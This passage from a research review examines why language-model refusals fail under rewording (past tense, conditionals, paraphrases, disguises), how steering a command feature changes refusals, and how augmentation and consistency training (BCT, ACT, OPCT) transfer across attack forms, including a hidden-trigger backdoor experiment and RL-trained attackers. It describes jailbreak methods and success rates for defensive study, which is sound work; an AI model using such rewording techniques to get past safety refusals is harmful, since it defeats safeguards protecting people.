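A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To find out what causes refusals, Klerings and colleagues changed Gemma-2 2B's activations directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active for any input. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, and another language model had given each feature a short label.

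They looked for features in the first five layers that could influence refusal later on. For a feature with direction d_i, they calculated

$$d_i\cdot\nabla R$$

where R is how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction and ∇R, its gradient, is the change in the earlier activations that would raise R fastest. A large value means that strengthening the feature should make a refusal more likely. From the features with the highest values, they kept those that were more active in commands than in conditionals in a separate collection of texts, and chose promising ones by their labels. The most effective had the label "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

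Across the seven other forms, Gemma-2 2B had given 97 harmful answers. Strengthening this one feature turned all 97 into refusals. It also turned between 49% and 66% of the answers to borderline benign requests into refusals, depending on the form. Three randomly chosen features, strengthened by the same amount, stopped only 18% of the harmful answers on average. Similar features in two larger models gave similar results:

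| Model | Harmful answers that became refusals | Borderline benign answers that became refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 97% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98% | 44% |

Klerings and colleagues compare the mechanism to a soft AND gate, in which a refusal needs both a sign of harm and a sign that the user is giving a command. This fits their finding that models almost never refuse everyday commands. But the gate must be very soft, because weakening the feature in harmful commands ended refusal in only 23% of cases, and only 8% of the commands produced harmful content. They suggest in their conclusion that syntax is a necessary condition for refusal, but Gemma-2 2B gave no harmful answer to 98 of the 100 statements or 76 of the 100 conditionals, none of which were commands.

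The random features are also a weak comparison. Klerings and colleagues chose the command feature because they expected it to raise the refusal signal, and they tuned its strength to do so, but they did neither for the random features. A fairer control would use features that raise the refusal signal just as much but are unrelated to grammar. Without that control, the experiment shows that the command feature can cause refusals, but it's less clear that grammar is the reason.

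The feature's label was "instructions" in Qwen-2.5 and "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions" in Llama-3.1. These labels describe what the user wants as much as how the sentence is built. Someone who asks for instructions is more likely to use them than someone who asks what other people have done, so a model's reaction to the difference isn't entirely superficial. The model still fails when it gives the same instructions in response to a question about other people.

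### Commands in the training data

If refusal depends partly on a command signal, the model presumably acquired that dependence in training. Klerings and colleagues examined the data behind three open model families. They sorted the last sentence of each English prompt into commands and questions, and found these shares of commands:

| Model family | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
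|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | not reported |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice. The count did not cover conditionals or nominalized requests, the two forms that Gemma-2 2B handled worst. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the gap between forms was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages widened it for some forms and narrowed it for others.

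In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety examples are more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data. Klerings and colleagues argue that the imbalance in the remaining data is strong enough to outweigh this. But it is unclear why that imbalance would make models refuse commands more, because nearly all the commands in ordinary data receive helpful answers. Suppose 5% of a training set consists of refusals, split evenly between commands and questions, and 85% of the remaining examples are commands. Then about 3% of all commands end in a refusal, compared with 15% of all questions. A model that used grammatical mood as a simple cue would therefore refuse questions more often, but the models refused commands more often.

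The safety data may also be imbalanced. They often include harmless requests with helpful answers. If most of the questions are harmless and most of the commands are harmful, the model could learn to refuse commands, even if the data contain similar numbers of questions and commands overall. To check for this, researchers would need to count each grammatical form separately for refused and answered requests.

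In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of queries in VLGuard, a safety training set for models that take an image along with a text query. One common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless queries, while "share" opened only harmful ones. A LLaVA-1.5 7B model fine-tuned on this data gave harmful answers to 0.23% of the harmful queries. When Chen and colleagues reworded those queries to begin with the common question word, the rate rose to 55% within three attempts. Rewordings without that word had little effect. Starting harmless queries with "share" raised refusals from 4.5% to 92%. The accidental pattern of opening words in the training data had thus caused both the harmful answers and the needless refusals.

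Whole sentence patterns can have similar effects. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, using a separate pattern of parts of speech for each subject. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another subject. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model relied on the pattern and still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

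Shaib and colleagues then attached sentence patterns from other training data to 1,000 harmful requests. Text from a set of reasoning exercises that contained no refusals cut OLMo-2 7B's refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%. When they replaced the words of that text with synonyms but kept the grammar the same, the refusal rate was 36%, so the effect must have depended heavily on the exact words, not just the grammar. Text from mathematics exercises, which presumably also contain few refusals, raised the refusal rate in eight of ten variants, so patterns from data with few or no refusals evidently do not always make a model more willing to answer.

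Retraining provides the most direct evidence that training data cause the dependence on grammar. When Klerings and colleagues trained a model on refusals of requests in several grammatical forms, most of the gap between forms closed, but the model was then most likely to answer harmful requests phrased as commands.

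## Does training on one rewording protect against others?

A model fine-tuned to refuse harmful past-tense questions might also refuse harmful requests that differ from its training examples in topic, in wording (such as "in the 1800s" instead of "in the past"), or in form (such as a conditional instead of the past tense). Protection against other forms matters most, because developers would then need to train on only a few kinds of rewording. The fall from 74% to about zero in the 2024 experiment covers only past-tense requests, so it doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo became better at refusing harmful requests in other forms.

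### New requests and new phrasings

A model trained to refuse harmful requests phrased in one form usually refuses new requests in that form too. Klerings and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful commands from a public training set into a model's fine-tuning data, then tested the model on JailbreakBench's commands. None of the 100 harmful commands succeeded in ten attempts, while 38 succeeded against a model trained without safety examples.

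New phrasings are harder. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, took the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests and had GPT-4o write about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each, with no instruction to get past refusals. They then tried every paraphrase once on several models of that year:

| Model | Original requests answered | Requests with at least one successful paraphrase | Average successes per 1,000 paraphrases |
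|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 68 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0 | 53 | 15 |

On average, GPT-4o gave no harmful answer to about 98% of the paraphrases, so its refusals generalized to most new phrasings. But someone who can try a thousand paraphrases needs only one to work. When Addepalli and colleagues used natural questions related more loosely to the original request, the number of requests with at least one success rose to about 90 on each of the three models.

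The count of 67 is sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and each request gets a thousand harmless answers, it would wrongly count about 63% of requests as successes. A stricter count is more convincing because a few stray errors would not produce it. On GPT-4o, 38 of the 100 requests had at least ten successful paraphrases. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these three models had already seen the original requests in training, since the models almost never answered them. If so, the results compare trained phrasings with untrained ones, but nobody outside the companies can confirm what the training data included.

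### Measuring transfer between forms

Transfer is a gain in correct refusals on a rewording that was absent from the training data. For training on form i and testing on form j, it can be written as

$$T_{i\to j}=\frac{\text{ASR}_j^{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_j^{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_j^{\text{before}}}$$

A value of 100% means training on form i stopped every attack in form j that had previously succeeded, and zero means it made no difference. A negative value means the model became easier to attack in form j. Dividing by the earlier rate is necessary because some forms start with much higher success rates than others. A fall of 20 points is a large improvement from 25% but a small one from 90%.

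Klerings and colleagues did not report transfer, but their results are enough to calculate it for training on commands. The "before" model here is a separate one trained on ordinary data with no safety examples, and the "after" model was trained on the same kind of data plus refusals of commands. All the rates allow ten attempts.

| Form tested | No safety examples | Refusals of commands | Transfer |
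|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 81% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 47% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 45% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 36% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 33% |
| Nominalized | 68% | 56% | 18% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 6% |

Transfer is partial and very uneven. Training on refusals of commands removed most of the successful attacks phrased as statements, about a third to a half of those phrased as questions, and almost none of those phrased as conditionals. Klerings and colleagues suggest that commands and statements express the harmful intent more explicitly. That fits the highest and lowest results in the table, since "I would like to know how to" is nearly a command, while a conditional is about a hypothetical person.

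Each form has only 100 requests, so the margin of error on a single rate can reach ten points. The four kinds of question in the middle of the table could easily change order in another run, but the difference between statements and conditionals is much too large to reverse. For conditionals, the fall from 90 successes to 85 is small enough to be chance.

Allowing ten attempts also makes transfer look weaker than it would on a single attempt. If every past-tense request had the same chance of success each time, an ASR@10 of 86% would correspond to about 18% per attempt, and 58% to about 8%. Transfer per attempt would then be 53% instead of 33%. The same calculation raises the figure for conditionals only from 6% to 16%. These figures are rough because some requests succeed more easily than others, but training on commands may have made past-tense attacks considerably less reliable without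 stopping an attacker who keeps trying.

A high transfer score can also be worthless, because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on every form. Transfer therefore needs to be reported together with the refusal rate on harmless requests in the same form. Those rates are missing for the retrained models, so some of the transfer in the table may come from the models refusing more often in general.

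### The missing experiment

The table shows only how refusals trained on commands transfer to other forms. A developer who adds past-tense refusals needs to know how those transfer, and the results may differ a lot. Past-tense requests are questions, so refusals learned from them might carry over well to questions in other tenses and less well to conditionals. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on past-tense refusals alone and then tested it on all the other forms.

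In such an experiment, researchers would fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on refusals of harmful past-tense questions and the other on refusals of the same requests phrased as commands. Both copies would get the same standard conversations and the same number of training steps. If the success rate of attacks phrased as conditionals then fell equally on both copies, the gain would come from the extra refusals and not from the past tense. If it fell further on the past-tense copy, the past-tense wording would have taught the model something that more commands could not. A third copy, trained only on standard conversations, would show how much of the change came from further training of any kind.

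Controls like these have overturned results before. *Counterfactual augmentation* means adding copies of training examples edited just enough to change the correct answer. Early work suggested that it made text classifiers more robust, but *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared it with adding a similar amount of ordinary data and found no advantage. Without that comparison, researchers would have credited the edits with an effect that any additional data could produce.

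*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, is a good model for the whole design. It used OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned it for ten simulated tasks, each with a single fixed instruction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it further on the same demonstrations, but replaced the instructions with 210 paraphrases. They also trained a control model on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, with the original instructions. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot completed its task.

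| Model | Original instruction | Trained paraphrases | Withheld paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control hardly improved on paraphrases, so the new wordings caused the gain, which extended to paraphrases that Li and colleagues had kept out of training. A second training run gave much the same result. Li and colleagues also tested instructions with typing errors and odd capitals, which the training had not included. These changes lowered the robot's success by 28.8 points before the training and by 6.8 points afterward, so the loss shrank by roughly three-quarters.

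A robot could cope with reworded instructions by ignoring them and guessing the task from the scene. To check for this, Li and colleagues gave the model instructions for a different task. It completed the task in the scene only 2.8% of the time, so it was still using the instructions. A language model could similarly resist past-tense rewording by refusing every past-tense question, so the experiment should also compare harmless questions across tenses, as described earlier.

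The robot result is encouraging, but refusal training may be a harder case. The withheld paraphrases were milder than the trained ones and differed from them mainly in polite phrases and filler words. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the evaluated paraphrases had changed the task, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. The robot also had only ten tasks to recognize, whereas there is no fixed list of harmful requests.

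The missing experiment is to train a separate model on each of Klerings and colleagues' eight forms and measure transfer from every form to every other. Each of their training runs took about five hours on two graphics processors. Training each model three times to measure chance variation would take 24 runs, or about five days on the same equipment.

### What a quick repair reveals

A small amount of fine-tuning can help researchers understand why a model failed. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposes fine-tuning a model on a few examples from a test on which it does unexpectedly badly, then measuring it again on both that test and the original one.

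If the model does well on both tests after training on the new examples, its original training data probably lacked variety, and the model was capable of the task all along. If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model itself. If the score on the original test falls, the new examples conflict with the old ones, perhaps because one set contains an accidental pattern.

They found all three results in tests of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to a sentence had lowered the models' accuracy, but training on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one of them. Misspelled words remained a problem for that model however many examples it was trained on. On a test of numerical reasoning, training on 100 examples closed the entire gap, but accuracy on the original test fell substantially.

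Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. They found that three simple rules were enough to answer more than 80% of the numerical test correctly. For instance, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct answer. The model had probably learned rules like these instead of learning to reason about numbers. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later reported a similar trade-off on questions about tables. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered tests but reduced it on the original ones.

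The past-tense failure seems most likely to come from a gap in the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo could quickly learn to refuse past-tense requests, which fits the evidence that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when the grammar changes. But this doesn't show which cue the model learned. It may have learned that harmful requests remain harmful in the past tense, or only to refuse questions beginning "How did people".

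Refusal data make this ambiguity worse. Liu and colleagues warn that their method is uninformative when nearly all the new examples have the same correct answer, because the model can succeed by always giving that answer. In refusal augmentation, the correct answer to every past-tense example is a refusal. Standard conversations counter this only if they include enough harmless past-tense questions. Under their method, damage like the rise in over-refusal in the 2024 experiment would be a warning sign.

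### Training on many disguises

Most direct evidence about untrained attacks comes from disguised requests, which add a story, a role or other context rather than only changing the grammar. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected about 5,700 kinds of disguise from real conversations with chatbots and combined two to seven at a time to rewrite harmful and harmless requests. It then fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B base model on 300,000 ordinary examples and different parts of this data, with up to 50,000 examples of each type.

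The first three columns of numbers below are attack success rates. The outside collection consists of attack templates that people wrote and shared online.

| Safety data added | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Outside collection | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
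| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on disguised requests protected against plain ones much better than the reverse. It removed 65% of the successful plain attacks, while training on plain requests removed 19% of the successful disguised ones. A disguised request usually contains a plain one, so a model that learns to find it has learned much of what it needs to handle plain requests. Transfer between grammatical forms may be just as lopsided, which is another reason not to estimate the effect of past-tense training from the results for commands.

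As expected, the harmless examples kept the model from refusing harmless disguised requests. Surprisingly, they also made it refuse more of the harmful requests it had not been trained on. Transfer from disguised requests to the outside collection was 76% with the harmless examples and 33% without them. Without them, the model probably learns to refuse anything disguised. When half the disguised examples have helpful answers, it has to use some other feature to tell the two halves apart, most obviously harm. However, removing the harmless examples also halved the amount of safety data, which may explain part of the difference.

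The researchers compared this data with a mixture of older, publicly available safety data that included material from the outside collection. The model trained on that mixture still had an ASR of 27.3% on the collection, nearly twice the 14.0% of the model trained on all four types. Variety may therefore have helped more than training on material from the collection, although the researchers suspect that the older data also contained poor answers.

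These are good results for broad training, but the outside collection presumably contains many of the same disguises as the chat logs, since both came from ordinary users trying to get past refusals. Broad training also took a lot of data. Adding 2,000 safety examples made a marked difference, but in a smaller version of the experiment the model needed up to 60,000, alongside 150,000 ordinary ones, before more than 95% of its responses were satisfactory.

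Narrower training has generalized less well. Kim, Park and Choi (2026) found in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that tuning a model to refuse some categories of unfinished harmful prompts did not protect it against most others. Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 9B trained on extra examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. This training works against attacks that supply the opening words of the answer, but it reduced the largest gap between commands and another grammatical form only from 25 percentage points to 19.

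### Precedents in images and text

Image recognition researchers met the same problem several years earlier. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on distorted photographs became better than people at recognizing images with the distortion they were trained on. But a network trained on one kind of speckled noise performed at about chance on another kind that looks much the same to a person.

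Training on more distortions did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Each network did well on all eight conditions it was trained on. But they identified only 11% to 14% of objects under the noise left out of their training, compared with 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

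Attackers can also combine distortions. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network to withstand tiny changes to the pixels of small photographs. It classified 71% of images correctly under that attack, but only about 9% when the attacker rotated and shifted the images instead. A network trained on both attacks classified 66% correctly even when the attacker could choose the more damaging one for each image. When the attacker combined weaker versions of the two, accuracy fell to 56%.

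Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in a simple statistical model, a classifier that resists one of these attacks must be vulnerable to the other, because each defense depends on features that the other attack can erase. No comparable result is known for grammatical forms. A past-tense question and a conditional can express the same harmful aim in the same words, so a model that based its refusals on that aim could refuse both.

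Results are more mixed in text classification, where training on one type of edit can improve accuracy on that type but reduce it on another. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied inference examples that people had edited to change the correct answer, such as by replacing "eating" with "drinking". They sorted the edits into types and trained a separate model on each of the larger types. The model trained on inserted words got 79% of new insertion examples right, compared with 75% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, it got 55% right, compared with 69% for the model trained on unedited examples.

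They explain this with a linear model that has several reliable features and some misleading ones. If the edits change only some of the reliable features, the others no longer vary with the correct answer, and the model learns to ignore those features as well as the misleading ones. Under their assumptions, augmentation does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

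Joshi and He also found evidence in the same study that variety helps. When they increased the number of edit types while keeping the amount of training data fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose. The model trained on the broadest type, replacing whole phrases, also beat the unedited baseline on word replacements, insertions and deletions, which it had not trained on, but it did worse on negations and quantities.

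Neither precedent matches refusal training closely. The image networks started from random weights, so they had never seen the noise left out of their training, whereas a language model has read many conditionals and past-tense questions before refusal training begins. Counterfactual edits, unlike rewordings, change the correct answer. The image results probably understate how well language models generalize, but they do show that training on many variations does not by itself guarantee general robustness.

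### Does breadth teach the concept?

The optimistic reading of these results is that varied training teaches a model to refuse requests because they are harmful. If every harmful training request is a past-tense question, the tense and the harm predict refusal equally well, and the model can rely on either. With eight forms in the data, each paired with harmless examples in the same form, no single form predicts refusal. Harm is then the simplest cue that works for all the examples. A pretrained model already has some internal representation of harm, so fine-tuning only has to connect refusal to it. The gain from harmless disguised requests in *WildTeaming at Scale* is the best evidence for this reading, and the robot's improvement on untrained typing errors also supports it.

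On a pessimistic reading, varied training only adds to the list of forms a model refuses. A large model can learn a separate cue for each form, and the training loss doesn't penalize this. The model would then appear robust on any test that uses the same forms. This reading fits the image networks that did well on every condition except the one left out of training, and the models that learned to refuse only some kinds of unfinished prompt. It also fits the smaller gap between forms that Klerings and colleagues found after training a model on reworded refusal examples, because they tested the model on the same eight forms they had used to reword the training data.

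The evidence from language models suggests that training on one rewording partially protects against others. Refusals generalize to similar forms, as they did from commands to statements, and adding varied examples with harmless counterparts seems to help them generalize further. It is still unclear whether they generalize to a form unlike anything in the training data.

Leaving out one form at a time would help show whether training on more forms teaches a model the concept or only covers more cases. Researchers could train models on two, four and seven forms, keeping the total number of examples the same, and test each model on a form left out of all the training sets. If the models learn the concept, the ASR on the missing form should keep falling as the number of trained forms rises. Otherwise, it should barely change unless a close relative of the missing form is added to the training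 data.

Conditionals would be a better form to leave out of training than passive questions, since training on refusals of commands barely generalized to conditionals. Passive questions would be an easy test for a model already trained on active ones, so good results there would not distinguish the two readings.

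## Training the model to answer every wording alike

Augmentation needs refusals that somebody has written or collected, while consistency training uses the model's own answers. If the model already refuses a harmful request in plain wording, developers can train it to treat altered versions of the request the same way.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to prefer this. Developers sometimes change their rules about what a model should refuse, and a fixed set of refusals then teaches the old rules. Such sets also often come from older models, whose weaker answers can make a newer model worse. Repeating one stock refusal may also make a model refuse more benign requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models answered more borderline benign requests after training on 15 phrasings of the refusal instead of one.

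### Copying the model's own answer

The simplest method is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers introduced in 2024 to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The developer records the model's answer y to a plain prompt x, then alters the prompt to x̃ and fine-tunes the model to answer x̃ with y. The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning, and only the source of the answer is new. When x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, so BCT amounts to augmenting the training data with altered requests paired with the model's own refusals. Irpan and colleagues describe it similarly.

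The training data paired harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with altered versions that asked for role-play, added text before or after the request, or hid it in a long list of harmless ones. It included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. None of the examples was a harmless request with a helpful answer, although BCT could use those in the same way.

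### Matching the model's activations

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the model's internal activations and uses no answers at all. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|L|\,|T|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{t\in T}\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here h is the activation vector at layer l and token position t, θ are the current weights, θ₀ are the weights before training, L is the set of layers, and T is the set of positions compared. The second term is fixed, so training can lower the loss only by moving the activations for the altered prompt toward those the model produced for the plain prompt before training.

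An experiment without any training tested whether ACT could work by copying activations from plain prompts into altered ones. The altered prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion 49% of the time normally and 86% when activations were replaced at every layer. Replacing them at a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, which is why ACT compares all layers.

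The method cannot compare all tokens, because an altered prompt contains tokens that the plain one lacks. Early attempts to match every position also made the model behave erratically. The method therefore compares only the longest identical sequence of tokens at the end of both prompts.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned off. The table's ASR columns give the attack success rate for disguised harmful requests from two collections, and the last two columns give the share of borderline benign requests that the model answered.

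| Training | ClearHarm, ASR | WildGuardTest, ASR | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

After BCT, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, averaged over the two harmful sets, but the model answered only 75.5% of the harmless requests. After ACT, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. Training with both at once gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

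The last row is the closest to ordinary augmentation, since it uses fixed answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Training on these answers stopped fewer attacks than BCT but kept the model more helpful. On the two Gemma 3 models, training on the older model's answers stopped more attacks than BCT but caused more over-refusal. On Gemma 3 4B, it cut the ClearHarm ASR from 88.8% to 3.9%, while BCT cut it to 33.7%. Training on the model's own answers preserved slightly more general knowledge on all three models, but these results do not show that a model's own answers are better targets for refusal training than another model's.

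It is uncertain how much BCT increases refusals of harmless requests. The two harmless sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, so the 75.5% figure has a margin of error of about nine points. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix into training, and they report that some training settings led to less over-refusal but smaller safety gains.

A larger problem is that the test mixed kinds of attack that were used in training with kinds that were not, and the results do not separate them. The fall from 67.8% to 2.9% is too large to come from familiar attacks alone unless they made up most of the test, but these figures do not show how well BCT works on a new kind of attack.

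The two methods also change the model differently. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy, BCT made its answers to the two versions of a prompt more alike, but its activations for them moved further apart. Learning to answer both wordings alike without representing them alike may be enough when only the grammatical form changes, because Klerings and colleagues' results suggest that models already recognize the harm in such requests and mainly fail to refuse.

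### Scoring the model's current answers

BCT generates its target answers once, before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained on such a fixed set tends to memorize the surface forms in it. In their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model writes a new answer to the altered prompt at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model scores that answer. The copy sees the plain prompt instead of the altered one. The score for token t is

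$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x}\big)-\log\pi_T\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\big)$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_T is the frozen copy and y_{<t} is the answer up to that point. Training lowers the average of δ over the model's own answers, which reaches zero only when the two give every token the same probability.

Suppose the model begins its answer to an altered harmful request with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 60%. The frozen copy, given the plain request, assigns "Sure" only 0.1%. Then δ is ln(0.6/0.001), or about 6.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the model begins with "Sorry", at 30% against the copy's 90%, δ is about −1.1 and training makes that word more likely. Training thus corrects the mistakes the model currently makes, whereas BCT only trains it on a finished refusal.

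Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version, and tested them on 100 others. BCT and OPCT did about equally well against a fixed set of disguised requests, with an ASR of 4% or less on every model. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it had not trained on. The table also gives scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test.

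| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, BCT | ASR, OPCT | Math, no defense | Math, BCT | Math, OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 7% | 88% |

OPCT stopped the attacker on more than 99% of requests on average. The paper gives 87% as BCT's defense rate in the abstract but as the attacker's success rate against BCT in the introduction. In the detailed results, the attacker succeeded against BCT on about 10% of requests on average, which makes the defense rate about 90%, close to the abstract's figure.

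BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little, because the training nearly destroyed the model's general ability. OPCT did much less damage to gpt-oss-20b, but Qwen3-8B's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 57% to 38%, which is more than the "minimal" loss in the paper's title. These tests measure general ability, not how often the models refuse borderline benign requests.

It is also unclear how much of OPCT's advantage comes from using the model's current answers. Han and colleagues trained BCT at ten times OPCT's learning rate, so each step changed the weights much more, which could explain some of the damage. OPCT also used far more computation, taking about 16 hours to train the three models, while BCT took about 20 minutes.

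The attacker may also have been weaker against OPCT because it learned from differences in score between its attempts. If nearly every attempt ends in a refusal, nearly every score is zero and the attacker has little to learn from. A stronger attacker, or one that began with a few successes, might do better. Still, the gap on the two Qwen models is good evidence that fine-tuning on fixed answers can look perfect on familiar attacks and leave weaknesses that a persistent attacker will find.

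### Transfer between threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared BCT with methods that match internal states. BCT barely changed how often disguised harmful requests succeeded. Averaged over five open models, the attack success rate stayed at 23% on JailbreakBench and rose from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm. A new method, which trains the model to distribute its attention similarly over the plain and disguised prompts, cut these rates to 16% and 27%. But it raised the JailbreakBench rate from 2% to 22% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before.

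This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of BCT on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gautam and colleagues had only 65 to 175 suitable requests per model and trained only a small set of added weights for 500 steps. Irpan and colleagues had more examples and chose the best of several learning rates for each model. Either difference could matter, so BCT probably works only with enough data and good tuning.

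Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. On Gemma 3 27B, BCT on disguised harmful requests cut sycophancy by more than half. It also made the model less likely to continue a harmful answer when an attacker had supplied its opening words. But the ASR on disguised requests rose from 49% to 51%, so greater resistance to disguises is unlikely to explain the other improvements.

The gains from consistency training may come from fine-tuning a model on its own answers, whatever the prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that fine-tuning on the model's own answers alone explained much of the improvement on some kinds of misbehavior. A test of consistency training therefore needs a control model fine-tuned on its own answers to unaltered prompts.

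Gautam and colleagues also report harmful transfer, but their main example is unreliable. They write that a model's attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87% after they trained it to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. An appendix gives the same numbers as refusal rates, which would make the change a large improvement.

A clearer result for the same model is that BCT made its answers more or less safe depending on where the prompt placed the same text. The prompts combined a question about the model's values with facts that invited it to adopt the persona of someone such as Hitler, and the answers were scored for safety from 0 to 100. When the facts came before the question, BCT raised the average score from 53 to 63. When they came after it, BCT lowered the score from 78 to 48.

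They came closest to testing new paraphrases in an experiment on hidden triggers. They fine-tuned models on harmful advice under a system prompt that described the bad behavior. The models then behaved well without that prompt, but on one dataset the models misbehaved in 29% to 40% of answers when the prompt was restored. BCT with fewer than 200 examples cut this to nearly zero. On the same dataset, it also held misbehavior to 3% or less under paraphrases of the prompt and indirect hints that BCT training had not included, so it did generalize beyond the exact wording. But these were paraphrases of a system prompt, not of harmful requests. The models had also learned to misbehave from a single wording of that prompt, which may be easier to undo than a weakness that appears in many forms.

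### Changes of tense and paraphrase

None of these studies tested changes of tense or grammatical mood on their own. Irpan and colleagues mostly leave the harmful request intact and surround it with other text, so their models can succeed by finding the request and ignoring the rest, but a past-tense question has no surrounding text to ignore. Han and colleagues' disguises are closer to real rewordings, because their printed examples retell the request as part of a story instead of repeating it. But the story is still an obvious addition that a model could learn to distrust.

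BCT and OPCT need only a pair of prompts, so a developer could apply them directly to changes of tense. ACT is harder to adapt because it matches activations over the ending that the two prompts share. "Explain how to bake bread." and "How did people bake bread?" share the words "bake bread", but the punctuation after them differs, so the shared ending may be only the marker that closes the prompt. Matching activations there could still have some effect, since ACT gave some protection against attacks that add text at the end. Aligning the shared words wherever they occur would let ACT match activations at more positions, but a thorough paraphrase may share no important words with the original.

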